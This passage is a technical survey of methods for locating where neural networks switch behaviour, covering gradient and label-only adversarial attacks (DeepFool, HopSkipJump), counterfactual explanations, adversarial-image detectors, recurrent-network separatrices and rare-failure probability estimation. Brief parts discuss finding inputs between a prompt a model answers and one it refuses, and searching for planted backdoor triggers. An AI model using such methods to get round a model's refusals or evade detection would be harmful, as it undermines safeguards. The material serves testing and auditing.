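For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the nearest switching point is 20/5 = 4. Subtracting 0.8 times w from x gives that point, (0.6, 0.8), where the margin is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

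The nearest switching point depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, both coordinates fall by 20/7, to about (0.14, 1.14). If it is the sum of the absolute changes, only the second coordinate changes, because it has the larger weight, and the nearest point is (3, −1).

When there are several rival behaviours, one computes the distance to the switching point for each and takes the smallest. The closest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 2 with ‖w‖ = 1 is 2 units away, but one that trails by 5 with ‖w‖ = 10 is half a unit away.

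### Curved borders

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to curved borders by applying it repeatedly. The algorithm approximates the margin linearly at the current point, moves to where that approximation is zero, and recomputes the gradient there, stopping when the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the average change it needed was 0.19% of the image's length as a vector, compared with 4.7% for a popular method that takes a single gradient step.

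The algorithm does not always find the nearest point. For example, if g(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, the border is an ellipse. At the starting point x = (3, 2), the margin is 21 and the linear formula estimates a distance of 1.23. The algorithm moves to (2.57, 0.85), then to (2.18, 0.34), and settles near (1.96, 0.20), which is 2.08 from the start. The nearest switching point is (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96. The algorithm misses it because it calculates each step towards the border from the current point, without accounting for the distance from x. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) therefore treats the distance found by such attacks as an upper bound.

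Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use general optimisation software to minimise the distance subject to the constraint. Because the software can stop at a point that is only locally the nearest, they begin with an altered network. They change the constants in its last layer until the input x is itself a tie, and stretch the activation functions so that gradients do not vanish. They then restore the original network in up to ten stages, solving the problem again at each stage, starting from the previous answer.

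In a second study, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared several solvers on a network that tells ships from planes. The solvers almost always agreed, and one type found a closer point than the others in fewer than 5% of images. This agreement suggests that the points were usually the nearest, but does not prove it. The linear formula was much less accurate, underestimating the distance by a factor of about 2 very close to the border and by a factor of 20 or more further out.

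Searching along the gradient's direction for the actual border improves the estimate and takes little compute. The distances found this way averaged 1.06 times the best known distances, but for 7% of images the search left the range of valid pixel values before it reached a border. In the ellipse example, the line along the starting gradient misses the border.

These searches give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest switching point. Ruling out a closer one requires a lower bound. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive one from the fact that a label can change only if the logits move far enough to reduce the margin g to zero. If the logit vector moves by at most L per unit change in the input, no switching point is closer than g/(√2·L). With g = 4 and L = 10, that distance is 0.28. For deep networks,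 the provable values of L are often so large that the bound is close to zero.

### When only the answer is visible

A tester who sees only the label, without scores or gradients, can still use bisection if they have one input on each side of the border. The tester queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. If the inputs are 10 units apart, ten queries locate a switching point to within 0.01 and twenty to within 0.00001. To find a first input on the other side, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) tries random changes of increasing size until the label flips.

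Bisection finds a switching point on the chosen line, but this is rarely the nearest one. In the linear example, bisecting between (3, 4) and (−1, 1) leads to (−0.33, 1.5), at a distance of 4.17 instead of 4. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a way to find a closer point from this one. The program tries many small random displacements around the point and records which label each one gets. It then averages the displacements, with opposite signs for the two labels, to estimate the direction perpendicular to the border. The program steps away from the border in that direction, then bisects back towards the original input. Over many rounds, the point moves along the border towards the original.

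*PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts this procedure to classifiers whose answers are random. Near the border, such a classifier gives either answer with almost equal probability, so a single query may send the bisection into the wrong half. The method therefore repeats each query, and it needs the most repeats there, where the search must be most precise.

### Confidence, influential features and bias

The flip-point studies used distance to the border for three purposes, the first of which was to judge confidence. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found confident mistakes near the border, some of them in two networks trained on handwritten digits, where more than 73% of the mistakes had a softmax score of 80% or higher. One network read an 8 as a 3 with a score of 98%. The border with "8" was 0.16 away, and the next nearest, with "5", was 0.56 away. For every misclassified image close to a border, the border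 with the correct label was the nearest or tied for nearest.

On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance to the nearest switching point was 0.022 for wrong classifications and 0.103 for correct ones. The first average comes from only about six mistakes, since the network was right on 94.7% of about 114 test cases. Every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4%, but a score of 98% can still be a warning if correct answers usually score 99.99%.

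In a more demanding comparison in 2026, Kalita and Singh changed images slightly in six ways, such as rotating or blurring them, and measured how stable the label and its score were. Over 201 evaluations, this stability score was worse than softmax at detecting mistakes on clean images in every family of models. For networks with fixed pretrained layers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Stability was more useful where the softmax scores were misleading. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 of its 255 levels, it separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax.

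The study used mild, undirected changes, so it does not test the distance to the nearest switching point. That distance is roughly the margin divided by the margin's steepness. The softmax score already reflects the margin, so distance can improve on softmax only if steepness differs systematically between right and wrong answers. Results on small networks from 2019 are weak evidence that it does in general.

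The second use was to find out which features matter. *Auditing and Debugging* applied the method to a network that rates credit applicants as good or bad risks. For one applicant rated bad, changing any single feature could not change the rating, and only 29 of the 190 pairs of features could. The nearest switching point differed from the applicant in five features, including the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of available credit in use. Another network predicts whether credit card customers will default. With all other features fixed, one customer's current bill had to fall from $3,913 to −$2,310,000 before the network predicted no default. The network's 81.8% accuracy on test cases did not reveal this flaw.

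The third use was to look for bias in networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one 25-year-old Black man, changing the recorded race altered the softmax score by at most 0.0007, which suggests neutrality, but it also moved the nearest switching point. With his education held at 11th grade, he would have had to be 41.9 years old and work 44.3 hours a week, among other changes, to reach that point. With his race changed to Asian, the figures were 32.4 years and 42.4 hours.

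Such results depend on how one measures distance. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's first study, one year of age counted as 1 unit, and changing a category such as race or sex counted as √2, or about 1.4. When changing race adds little distance, the nearest switching point will often involve a change of race. The distance measure doesn't explain why opposite changes occur at different rates, because both add the same distance. Among people with low predicted incomes, the nearest switching point changed women into men in 11% of cases and men into women in 0.2%.

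The auditors also used switching points to repair a network. They removed 70% of the young people from the credit card training data, after which age became the third most influential feature. They then added switching points that differed in age to the training data, with the original customers' labels, and retrained. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy on the test set stayed at about 81%.

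### Changes that nobody can see

For images, the nearest switching point usually looks the same as the original. In the flip-point study, an image of a ship that the network took for a plane was hard to tell apart by eye from its nearest switching point. This happens because small changes add up over many pixels. Suppose a margin is linear in the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by about 3.1, enough to turn a 95% preference for "dog" into a tie.

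The main objection to using these points as explanations is that an invisible pattern of noise does not tell a loan applicant or a doctor which meaningful change would alter the decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a search for an explanation can turn into an adversarial attack, because both look for a small change that flips the label. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) calls a changed input faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned, and plausible if it is consistent with real data. The invisible change shows how the network behaves, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about attacks, but it is not plausible.

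The usual reply is to search only among realistic inputs. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. At each step, the program adds noise to the image, lets the diffusion model clean it up, and then follows the classifier's gradient back through the cleaning process, which suppresses unrealistic changes. In one illustration, a classifier stops calling a person blond when the program darkens the hair, but also when it adds a beard, a visible change that exposes a flaw in the classifier.

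Even among realistic images, a classifier has small, unrepresentative fluctuations, and the nearest realistic switching point may just result from one of them. Bender and colleagues therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradient, using the original to check whether the label has changed. The resulting image changes show the classifier's broad trends rather than its local quirks, but they are no longer the smallest possible.

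The search also requires running the diffusion model at every step, and it will miss switching points among images that the model rarely produces. An attacker isn't limited to realistic images, so a distance measured only among them can make a network look safer than it is. *Counterfactual Training* proposes training the classifier so that its faithful changes are also plausible, but this doesn't help audit an existing classifier.

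Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, measured how much the restriction matters, using recordings of six hand movements, such as opening a clothes peg or turning a cube, from 34 volunteers wearing sensor gloves. For each of the 15 pairs of movements, they trained classifiers to tell the two apart, then tried to make the classifiers mistake one movement for the other by editing typical recordings of it. Two methods adjusted the signal freely, by following gradients or by other means. Two others replaced parts of it with parts of real recordings of the target movement.

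The first two methods succeeded in 84% and 83% of attempts, and the replacement methods in 19% and 30%. For the clothes peg and the clockwise turn of the large cube, edits by one of the free methods were about eight times as far from typical recordings of the target as edits by a replacement method. Some replacement edits were also unrealistic, with oscillations that no finger could make.

Zaidi and colleagues drew the results as a graph, with a node for each movement and an edge for each pair, weighted by how often the edits succeeded. Edits tended to succeed less often between movements that the classifiers told apart more accurately, but this could be chance (rank correlation −0.37 over the 15 pairs, p = 0.18).

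A negative correlation would not be surprising, since classes that are far apart should be easy to separate and hard to connect. The individual pairs are more informative. Classifiers separated the counter-clockwise turn of the large cube from touching the fingertips and from opening the peg, with 98.9% accuracy in each case. But 49% of edits crossed the first border and only 11% crossed the second, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how hard a border is to cross. These results come from one dataset, and an edit may have failed because the editing method was weak, not because no realistic route exists.

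### Directions that change the output and directions that do not

Moving a small distance from an input in most directions hardly changes a classifier's output. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the input, and let G = JᵀJ. A small step v changes the output by a distance of about √(vᵀGv). The output changes fastest along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue and, to first order, stays the same along any eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

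If we treat the linear margin with w = (3, 4) as the output, G has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16) and eigenvalues 25 and 0. A step of 0.1 along (0.6, 0.8) changes the margin by 0.5, and a step of any length along (−0.8, 0.6) does not change it. With ten classes, the output is locally sensitive to at most nine independent directions, because the ten probabilities sum to 1. An input of 3,072 numbers therefore has at least 3,063 independent directions in which the output is locally flat.

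Two algorithms, SiMEC and SiMExp, use this structure. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) introduced both for simple networks. SiMEC repeatedly steps along a randomly chosen flat direction, tracing out a set of inputs with the same output. SiMExp steps along a randomly chosen direction that is not flat to reach inputs with different outputs. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) applied both algorithms to transformers that classify images and text, where they operate on the vectors that represent image patches or tokens.

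Over 1,000 steps at the larger of two step sizes, SiMExp made two classes swap places in the ranking an average of 18.7 times on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 times on a collection of hateful and harmless posts. SiMEC caused an average of 0.12 swaps on the photographs and none on the posts. In one example, SiMExp changed a photograph of a cat until the network labelled it a dog, although it still looked like a cat.

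SiMExp does not look for the nearest switching point, because it chooses at random among the directions that change the model's output. It is better suited to exploring a model's behaviour around an input. If the top class changes between two steps, bisection between the inputs before and after the change can locate a switching point. The method is slow because each step computes all the eigenvectors of G, which takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size. For text, a step took about 0.3 seconds per token, so 1,000 steps for a single token took about five minutes.

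### Words

The search can handle discrete inputs when there are few options. For the income data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary represented each category as a 0 or a 1 and required exactly one category per question, such as marital status, to be 1. The search took about five seconds, compared with less than one second for purely numerical data.

For text, one option is to search among token vectors and then translate the result back into words. But the token nearest to a vector on the border may lie well to one side of the border. Benfenati and colleagues choose the replacement with a model trained to fill in missing words, and their 2024 version tried the five highest-scoring words for each position. The translation preserves behaviour well for SiMEC but less well for SiMExp, where the predictions for the vectors and for the translated inputs often differed. Only 10.9% of the mismatched predictions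 came back into agreement as the search continued for up to 1,000 steps.

The alternative is to measure distance as the number of replaced tokens and search among real texts. Testing all three million one-token neighbours of a 20-token prompt is feasible for a small model, but about 4.4 trillion texts differ from the prompt in two tokens. Searches therefore usually use the gradient to shortlist replacements and run the model only on those. The shortlist can miss the best replacement, because the gradient is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The gradient may also be no help in finding a planted trigger, a phrase that someone has trained the model to react to.

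Even an exhaustive search that measures distance by the number of tokens changed may miss the switching point nearest in meaning. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one token but may reverse the meaning of a request, while a paraphrase may change every token and keep the meaning. If a model responds differently after the first change, it may be responding correctly to a different request. Pairs with the same meaning but different behaviour are more revealing for testing, so the search also needs a measure of similarity in meaning.

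## How is a crossing between two known states found?

Testers often have two examples, such as a prompt that a model answers and a similar one that it refuses. The simplest way to find a switch between them is to bisect the straight line from one to the other, which a tester can do with only the model's labels.

Bisection finds only one crossing, which may not be the most useful one. Let t run from 0 at the first example to 1 at the second, and suppose that the label flips at t = 0.22, 0.28 and 0.8. The query at 0.5 returns the first example's label, so bisection discards everything before 0.5 and converges on 0.8, missing the crossing nearest the first example. Scanning the line first helps only if the steps are small enough. Steps of 0.1 miss the flips at 0.22 and 0.28 because the labels at 0.2 and 0.3 are the same, while steps of 0.05 detect them because the label at 0.25 is different.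 If the margin can change by at most L per unit of length, a gap of length h between two scanned points contains no crossing when their margins have the same sign and the absolute values of those margins add up to more than Lh.

A straight line can also pass through inputs that belong to neither regime. The midpoint between a photograph of a dog and one of a deer is a double exposure, which a classifier might label "fence". Bisecting on the dog–deer margin may then lead to a point where the two classes tie for second place and the label does not change. In chemistry, a straight path between two states can similarly cross an energy ridge far above the pass. In the double well E = (x² − 1)² + 2y², for example, the line from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) reaches an energy of 3, although the saddle is at 1. For two behaviours A and B of a network, −ln(P(A) + P(B)) can serve as the energy. It is low where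 the network shows either behaviour and high where it shows neither, so a good path between the examples keeps it low throughout.

Two texts have no midpoint, but a search between them can instead replace the tokens of one with those of the other, one at a time. If two prompts of equal length behave differently and differ in eight tokens, this gives a chain of nine prompts. Three bisection queries then find two neighbouring prompts that differ in one token and behave differently. The result depends on which of the 40,320 possible replacement orders is used, and many of the prompts in between may be nonsense.

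### Joining two inputs of one class

Bisection doesn't apply when both examples show the same behaviour, but the line between them may still leave the regime and return. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) looked for paths that stay inside the regime. They measured the loss −ln p along each path, where p is the probability that the network gives to the examples' shared class. A loss of 0.0001 means p = 99.99%. Any loss below 0.69 guarantees that the class is still the top label, because p is then above one half.

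Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two images A and C of one class, both with a loss of around 0.0001 or less, and compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced blends of the two.
2. Pick the blend with the highest loss, B.
3. Lower the loss at B by 1,024 steps of gradient descent on its pixels, moving only at right angles to the line from A to C. Penalties keep the new image, B′, close to B and discourage differences between neighbouring pixels.
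4. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines. If the loss on either piece still rises above 0.001, repeat the procedure on that piece.

B moves only at right angles to the line, which stops it from sliding back towards A or C. The nudged elastic band method similarly keeps its images from sliding into energy minima.

Most of the experiments used GoogLeNet, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. One round was usually enough for two real photographs. In the plotted examples, the highest loss on the new path was at most a tenth of the highest loss on the straight line. The largest change to any pixel between B and B′ was 1–5% of the brightest pixel's value, so the images along the old and new paths look almost the same. Vrabel and colleagues found similar paths in other image classifiers, including a vision transformer and several smaller networks.

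They then looked for a difference between ordinary and adversarial images, using 5,000 pairs of real photographs of the same class and 5,000 pairs of one real photograph and one adversarial image. Each adversarial image was a photograph of something else, altered until the network assigned it to the real photograph's class. The table describes the straight lines between the two images in each pair, before any rerouting. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the losses at its two ends.

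| Pair | Highest loss, mean | Highest loss, median | Barrier, mean | Barrier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and real | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Real and adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

The barrier is a fairer measure than the height, because more than half of the height for real pairs came from photographs that the network already classified poorly, with an average loss of 1.27 at the worse end. At the median barrier, the probability of the class drops to about 63% of its value at the worse end for real pairs, and to about 0.5% for adversarial pairs.

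Low-loss paths to adversarial images also exist, but they have more bends. In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet labelled it a golf ball. The first round of rerouting between this image and a real golf ball left new peaks well above the threshold, and further rounds removed them. The researchers suggest that adversarial images lie near the edge of the region the network assigns to a class, because they started out as images of something else.

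### Why such paths might exist

Vrabel and colleagues propose an explanation from percolation theory, which physicists developed to describe porous materials. In a grid where each cell is open with probability p, independently of the others, the open cells form small separate clusters when p is small. Above a critical value of p, they join into a network that spans the whole grid. This critical value is about 0.59 for a flat square grid and falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

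To apply this to a network, one divides the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly varies within each, and treats neighbouring cubes with nearly the same output as connected. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, each cube shares a face with 6,144 others. If 1% of those nearly match its output, a path has about 61 ways to continue from each cube. In a plane, 1% would give an average of 0.04 ways to continue, and a path would end almost at once. The conjecture is that in a network with random weights, the probability that two inputs with similar outputs are connected approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

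In one experiment supporting this, researchers generated two inputs from noise that an untrained ResNet18 assigned to the same class with a loss below 0.0005. Two rounds of the procedure joined the inputs by a four-piece path along which the loss stayed below 0.001. During training, the average barrier on straight lines between such inputs fell at first, then levelled off and became more variable.

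The conjecture has no full proof, because the outputs of neighbouring cubes are far from independent. The researchers expect this dependence to help, since the correlation tends to be positive and similar cubes would cluster together. Positive correlation alone is not enough, however. If the output is x₁², nearby inputs have nearly equal outputs, and the output is 1 at both x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Every path between those inputs still passes through x₁ = 0, where the output is 0, however many other dimensions there are. The argument therefore needs some further property of networks that rules out such cases. It also covers only random weights, and the researchers call their explanation for the nearly straight paths in trained networks speculative.

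### A detector for adversarial images

The difference in barriers can also help detect attacks. For each class, the detector stores one reference image that the network classifies confidently. For a new image, it computes the loss along the straight line to the reference image of the predicted class. A simple classifier then compares the shape of this loss curve and the sorted logits with those of known ordinary and adversarial images. The detector doesn't need access to the network's internal layers.

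Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on a VGG-16 network, using an existing benchmark with five attacks and five other detectors. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly. The "best other" column gives the highest score among the five other detectors for each attack, so it does not describe any single detector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, line detector | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, line detector | CIFAR-100, best other |
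|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

FGSM, BIM and PGD only push the image away from its correct class. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack steer it towards a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct barrier. The researchers report that their method outperforms the others on these two attacks, but on CIFAR-100 one rival method did better against DeepFool. They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for images with a low barrier, and they note that such attackers defeat most current defences.

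### Are regimes isolated?

A loss peak on the straight line between two inputs of the same class does not show that they lie in separate regions, because a slightly bent path may avoid it. Nearly flat paths connect sets of trained weights in a similar way. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path between every pair of same-class inputs they tested, so the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class looks more like one connected region than several separate ones. The border of such a region can still be sharp. For example, a line divides a plane into two connected halves, however abruptly the output changes at the line.

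The result is weaker than it sounds, because finding B′ is very similar to constructing an adversarial image. The midpoint between two photographs of jackfruit looks like a blurred double exposure, and adding a faint pattern of pixels is enough to make the network classify it as jackfruit with high confidence. The connecting path may therefore run through images that no person would classify as jackfruit. The class could still be split into several disconnected pieces if only realistic photographs are counted.

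The same caution applies to the basins in language-model activations. Finlayson and colleagues measured their velocity barriers along circles, and a path that leaves the circle might avoid the peak. Vrabel and colleagues tested only image classifiers and note that their method needs continuous inputs, so it would need changes to work on models that read tokens.

### Fixed points of recurrent networks

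Recurrent networks have basins of attraction in the strict sense, and their stable states often represent decisions or memories. To find the boundary between two stable states by bisection, one starts the network at the midpoint of the line between them, runs it until it settles, keeps the half of the line whose ends settle to different states, and repeats.

This becomes slow close to the separatrix. Suppose that the state moves according to

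dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = −y

The system settles at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The separatrix between these two states is the line x = 0, which contains a saddle at (0, 0). Near this line, x grows like eᵗ, so a state that starts at x = 0.1 takes about 2.3 units of time to move a distance of order 1, and one that starts at x = 0.000001 takes about 14.

Simulation also almost never reaches the saddle. A run from (0.000001, 1) comes within about 0.0014 of it and then turns away towards (1, 0). Running time backwards doesn't help, because the state then escapes along y.

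Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this problem by searching for points where the state does not move. If dx/dt = f(x) is the rule of motion for the whole state, they minimise

q(x) = ½‖f(x)‖²

Here q is half the squared speed, not the committor, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. In the example, q = ½(x − x³)² + ½y². Its slope in x is (x − x³)(1 − 3x²), which has the same sign as x when x is between −0.58 and 0.58. The saddle is therefore stable under the search's motion, though not under the system's own. Every search that starts in this range ends at the saddle, whereas a simulation reaches it only from the line x = 0.

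They applied this to a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs sets the matching output to +1 or −1, and the network has to hold that value until the next pulse on the same input. They started searches from 600 states the network had passed through while switching between memories, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and two had four unstable directions. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. Only 12 pairs of memories differ in one bit, so some pairs had more than one saddle between them.

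To check that the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of one switch's input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory. This is good evidence that the network uses that saddle. The two points with four unstable directions had no obvious function.

The search can also stop where q is small but not zero. This is the same flaw that Frye and colleagues found in searches of loss surfaces, but here such points can be informative. Sussillo and Barak give the example

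dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

For a = 0.3 there is no fixed point, but q has a minimum at (0.5, 0.65). The state moves at a speed of about 0.21 there, compared with 2.5 at (0, 2). Paths from many starting points converge and pass through this slow region, which the paper calls the ghost of a fixed point. Over a short time, a network at a ghost behaves much as if it had settled. The value of q at the end of a search shows whether the search found a ghost or a true fixed point.

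The stable directions of a saddle with one unstable direction span a flat surface, which approximates the separatrix only near the saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for extending this surface outwards in networks built from ReLUs. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the separatrix is exactly flat near the saddle. The algorithm samples points on the flat piece, runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions, fits a new flat or curved piece to the points there, and repeats. Running the network backwards requires each state to have only one possible predecessor. A penalty during training encourages this, so the method is harder to apply to a network that someone else has already trained.

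### The Separatrix Locator

The Separatrix Locator does not need a saddle. Dabholkar and Barak looked for a function that would do for the separatrix what q does for fixed points, and UniReps published an improved version. The idea is to summarise the whole state x by one number, ψ(x), that behaves like the simplest system with two stable states:

dψ/dt = λ(ψ − ψ³)

Here λ is a positive constant that sets how fast ψ changes. If ψ is positive, it goes to 1, if it is negative, it goes to −1, and if it is exactly 0, it stays there. States with ψ = 0 therefore never reach either stable state, so they form the separatrix.

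By the chain rule, ψ changes at the rate ∇ψ·f as the state moves, so the requirement becomes

∇ψ·f = λ(ψ − ψ³)

One can check this equation at any single state without running the network. In the two-variable example above, ψ = x solves the equation with λ = 1 and is zero on the line x = 0. For larger systems, a second neural network represents ψ. Training reduces the average squared difference between the equation's two sides at randomly sampled states.

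The original method used the simpler equation ∇φ·f = λφ. In the example, its solution is φ = x/√(1 − x²), which a neural network has trouble fitting because it becomes infinite at the stable states. The improved version replaces φ with the bounded function ψ = φ/√(1 + φ²), which equals x in the example.

Several useless functions, such as ψ = 0 everywhere, also satisfy the equation. To exclude ψ = 0, the training loss divides the average squared difference by the same average computed after shuffling the right-hand values among the sampled states. A true solution makes the original average small and leaves the shuffled one large. For ψ = 0 both are zero, so it has no advantage.

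Another useless solution is zero throughout one basin. In the example, ψ could be x for positive x and 0 for negative x, which would mark the whole left basin as part of the separatrix. Adding a penalty equal to the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance discourages this. If the samples have x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty is 0 for ψ = x and 0.6 for the useless solution.

Finally, ψ may be zero on only part of the separatrix. Suppose that y follows the same rule as x, so that dy/dt = y − y³. There are now four stable states, and the separatrix consists of both axes. But ψ = x still solves the equation and misses the line y = 0. Dabholkar and Barak therefore train several functions, each on states sampled around a different known point of the separatrix, and combine them so that the result is zero wherever any of them is. They find these points by bisection between stable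 states, so the method still needs some simulation to find a few crossings, which it then extends to a whole surface.

The largest test used the 668-unit recurrent network, which researchers had fitted to recordings from the motor cortex of mice. The testers located its two stable states by simulation and drew random smooth curves from one to the other. They found the true crossing on each curve by bisection with simulated runs, then compared it with the point where ψ = 0. According to UniReps, the two agreed closely. Random curves are a better test than a single straight line because each crosses the separatrix at a different place. However, they all connect the same two states, so parts of the surface far from both remain untested. In an 11-dimensional model of gut bacteria, Dabholkar and Barak also found that the surface where ψ = 0 matched a border that earlier researchers had mapped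 by simulating a grid of starting states.

Once ψ is known, the program finds the switching point nearest a given state by ordinary minimisation, starting near that state and reducing |ψ| plus a penalty on the squared distance from it. The resulting push can be shorter than one towards the other stable state. For example, if the stable states are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the separatrix is the line x + 2y = 0, a push from the first state towards the second crosses the separatrix after a distance of 1, while the shortest push reaches it at (−0.8, 0.4), a distance of 0.45. In the 668-unit network, the pushes found with ψ were smaller than pushes towards the other stable state or towards randomly found points on the separatrix. This is a modest test because neither alternative tries to minimise the distance.

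Dabholkar and Barak have no guarantee that a small error in the equation gives a small error in the separatrix's position, so a tester should confirm a proposed crossing by running the network from both sides of it. The method also requires the rule of motion at every sampled state, which is available for an artificial network but not for a living brain. Bisection is simpler for finding a single crossing, but learning ψ is more worthwhile when one needs many crossings or a gradient that points towards the border.

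### What a transformer would need

The equation for ψ assumes one fixed rule f that acts for as long as the state needs to settle. A transformer has no such rule, so one would need a separate function ψₗ for each layer l, with each matched to the next:

ψₗ(h) = ψₗ₊₁(Fₗ₊₁(h))

Here h is the activation after layer l, and Fₗ₊₁ is the computation of the following layer. At the last layer, ψ is the margin g. Because attention mixes positions, h must include every token's activations, which is 409,600 numbers for a text of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each.

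These functions need no training. To compute ψₗ(h), one runs the remaining layers from h and takes the margin, and one backward pass gives its gradient. The Separatrix Locator has to train such a function for a recurrent network, but for a single pass the margin already serves this purpose. A trained approximation could still save computation if it predicted the margin from an early layer.

Another option is to replace the layers with a single rule. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) treats a network's layers as steps in time and trains a surrogate to predict how internal representations change from input to output. One could search the surrogate for a separatrix, but the result would hold for the original network only if the surrogate is accurate near that border. Chemists' surrogates were least accurate near transitions when their training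 data contained only stable molecules, and a surrogate trained on ordinary text could have the same weakness.

The idea behind ψ fits better when a language model writes a long answer, because the same network then runs once per token. Tokens are discrete and the model samples them at random, so ∇ψ·f has no direct meaning, but the committor obeys a similar one-step rule. The probability that a text ends in behaviour B equals the average of that probability after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to choose that token. One could train a second network to satisfy this rule without generating every answer in full. A constant function also satisfies the rule, just as ψ = 0 satisfies the other equation, so training would also need finished texts whose behaviour is known.

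## How are rare switching inputs found, and how is their probability estimated?

To estimate how often real inputs will switch the network's behaviour, testers first describe the inputs it will receive, such as all slightly noisy versions of a photograph. They then estimate what share of these inputs produces the unwanted output, which may never have appeared in testing. Finding the nearest switching point is not enough to determine this share.

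Plain sampling draws n inputs at random and counts the hits, meaning those that trigger the switch. If the true probability is p, the expected number of hits is np and the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A 10% error therefore requires about 100 hits, or about 10¹¹ runs of the network if p is one in a billion. Shorter tests usually find no hits, which gives only an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 65,536 runs without a failure, for example, the failure rate could be 1 in 22,000 or 1 in 10²⁰.

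### Multiplying larger probabilities

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study the transmission of particles, replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input x is to the rare event, with the event itself at s(x) ≥ 0. For a switch from behaviour A to behaviour B, a natural choice is the margin of B over A. Now choose rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An input above one threshold is also above all the earlier ones, so

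P(s ≥ L_k) = P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}) × P(s ≥ L_{k−1})

Applying this repeatedly gives

P(s ≥ 0) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

where P_k is the share of inputs above threshold k−1 that are also above threshold k.

A probability of one in a billion is a product of nine factors of 0.1. If we estimate each factor from n independent samples, its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n. The relative variances of the nine factors add up to 81/n, and a 10% error requires 81/n = 0.01, so n = 8,100. This takes 72,900 samples in total, while plain sampling would need 10¹¹. A probability of one in 10¹⁸ has twice as many factors, each needing twice as many samples, so the total is 291,600, compared with 10²⁰ for plain sampling.

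For example, a standard normal number has about a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 6. The thresholds that each keep a tenth of the remaining samples are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00. With a network, nobody knows the thresholds beforehand, so adaptive multilevel splitting sorts the scores of the current samples and sets the next threshold at the score that a chosen share of them reach.

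To get a full set of samples above each threshold, the program copies the survivors until there are n samples again, then moves each copy by a random walk. At each step it proposes a small random change and rejects it if the score would fall below the threshold. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability that depends on how likely the new input is compared with the old one. In the normal example, suppose the threshold is 3.09 and a copy is at 3.2. The program always rejects a move to 3.0 and accepts a move to 3.5 with probability 0.37, because 3.5 is 0.37 times as likely as 3.2. This procedure, called Metropolis–Hastings, spreads the copies over the region above the threshold in the right proportions if the walk is long enough.

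The moves take most of the computation. With 1,000 steps per copy, the eight rounds of moves would add about 65 million runs, still about 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling needs. If each copy takes too few steps, copies of the same survivor stay similar, and the error is larger than the formula gives.

### Image classifiers

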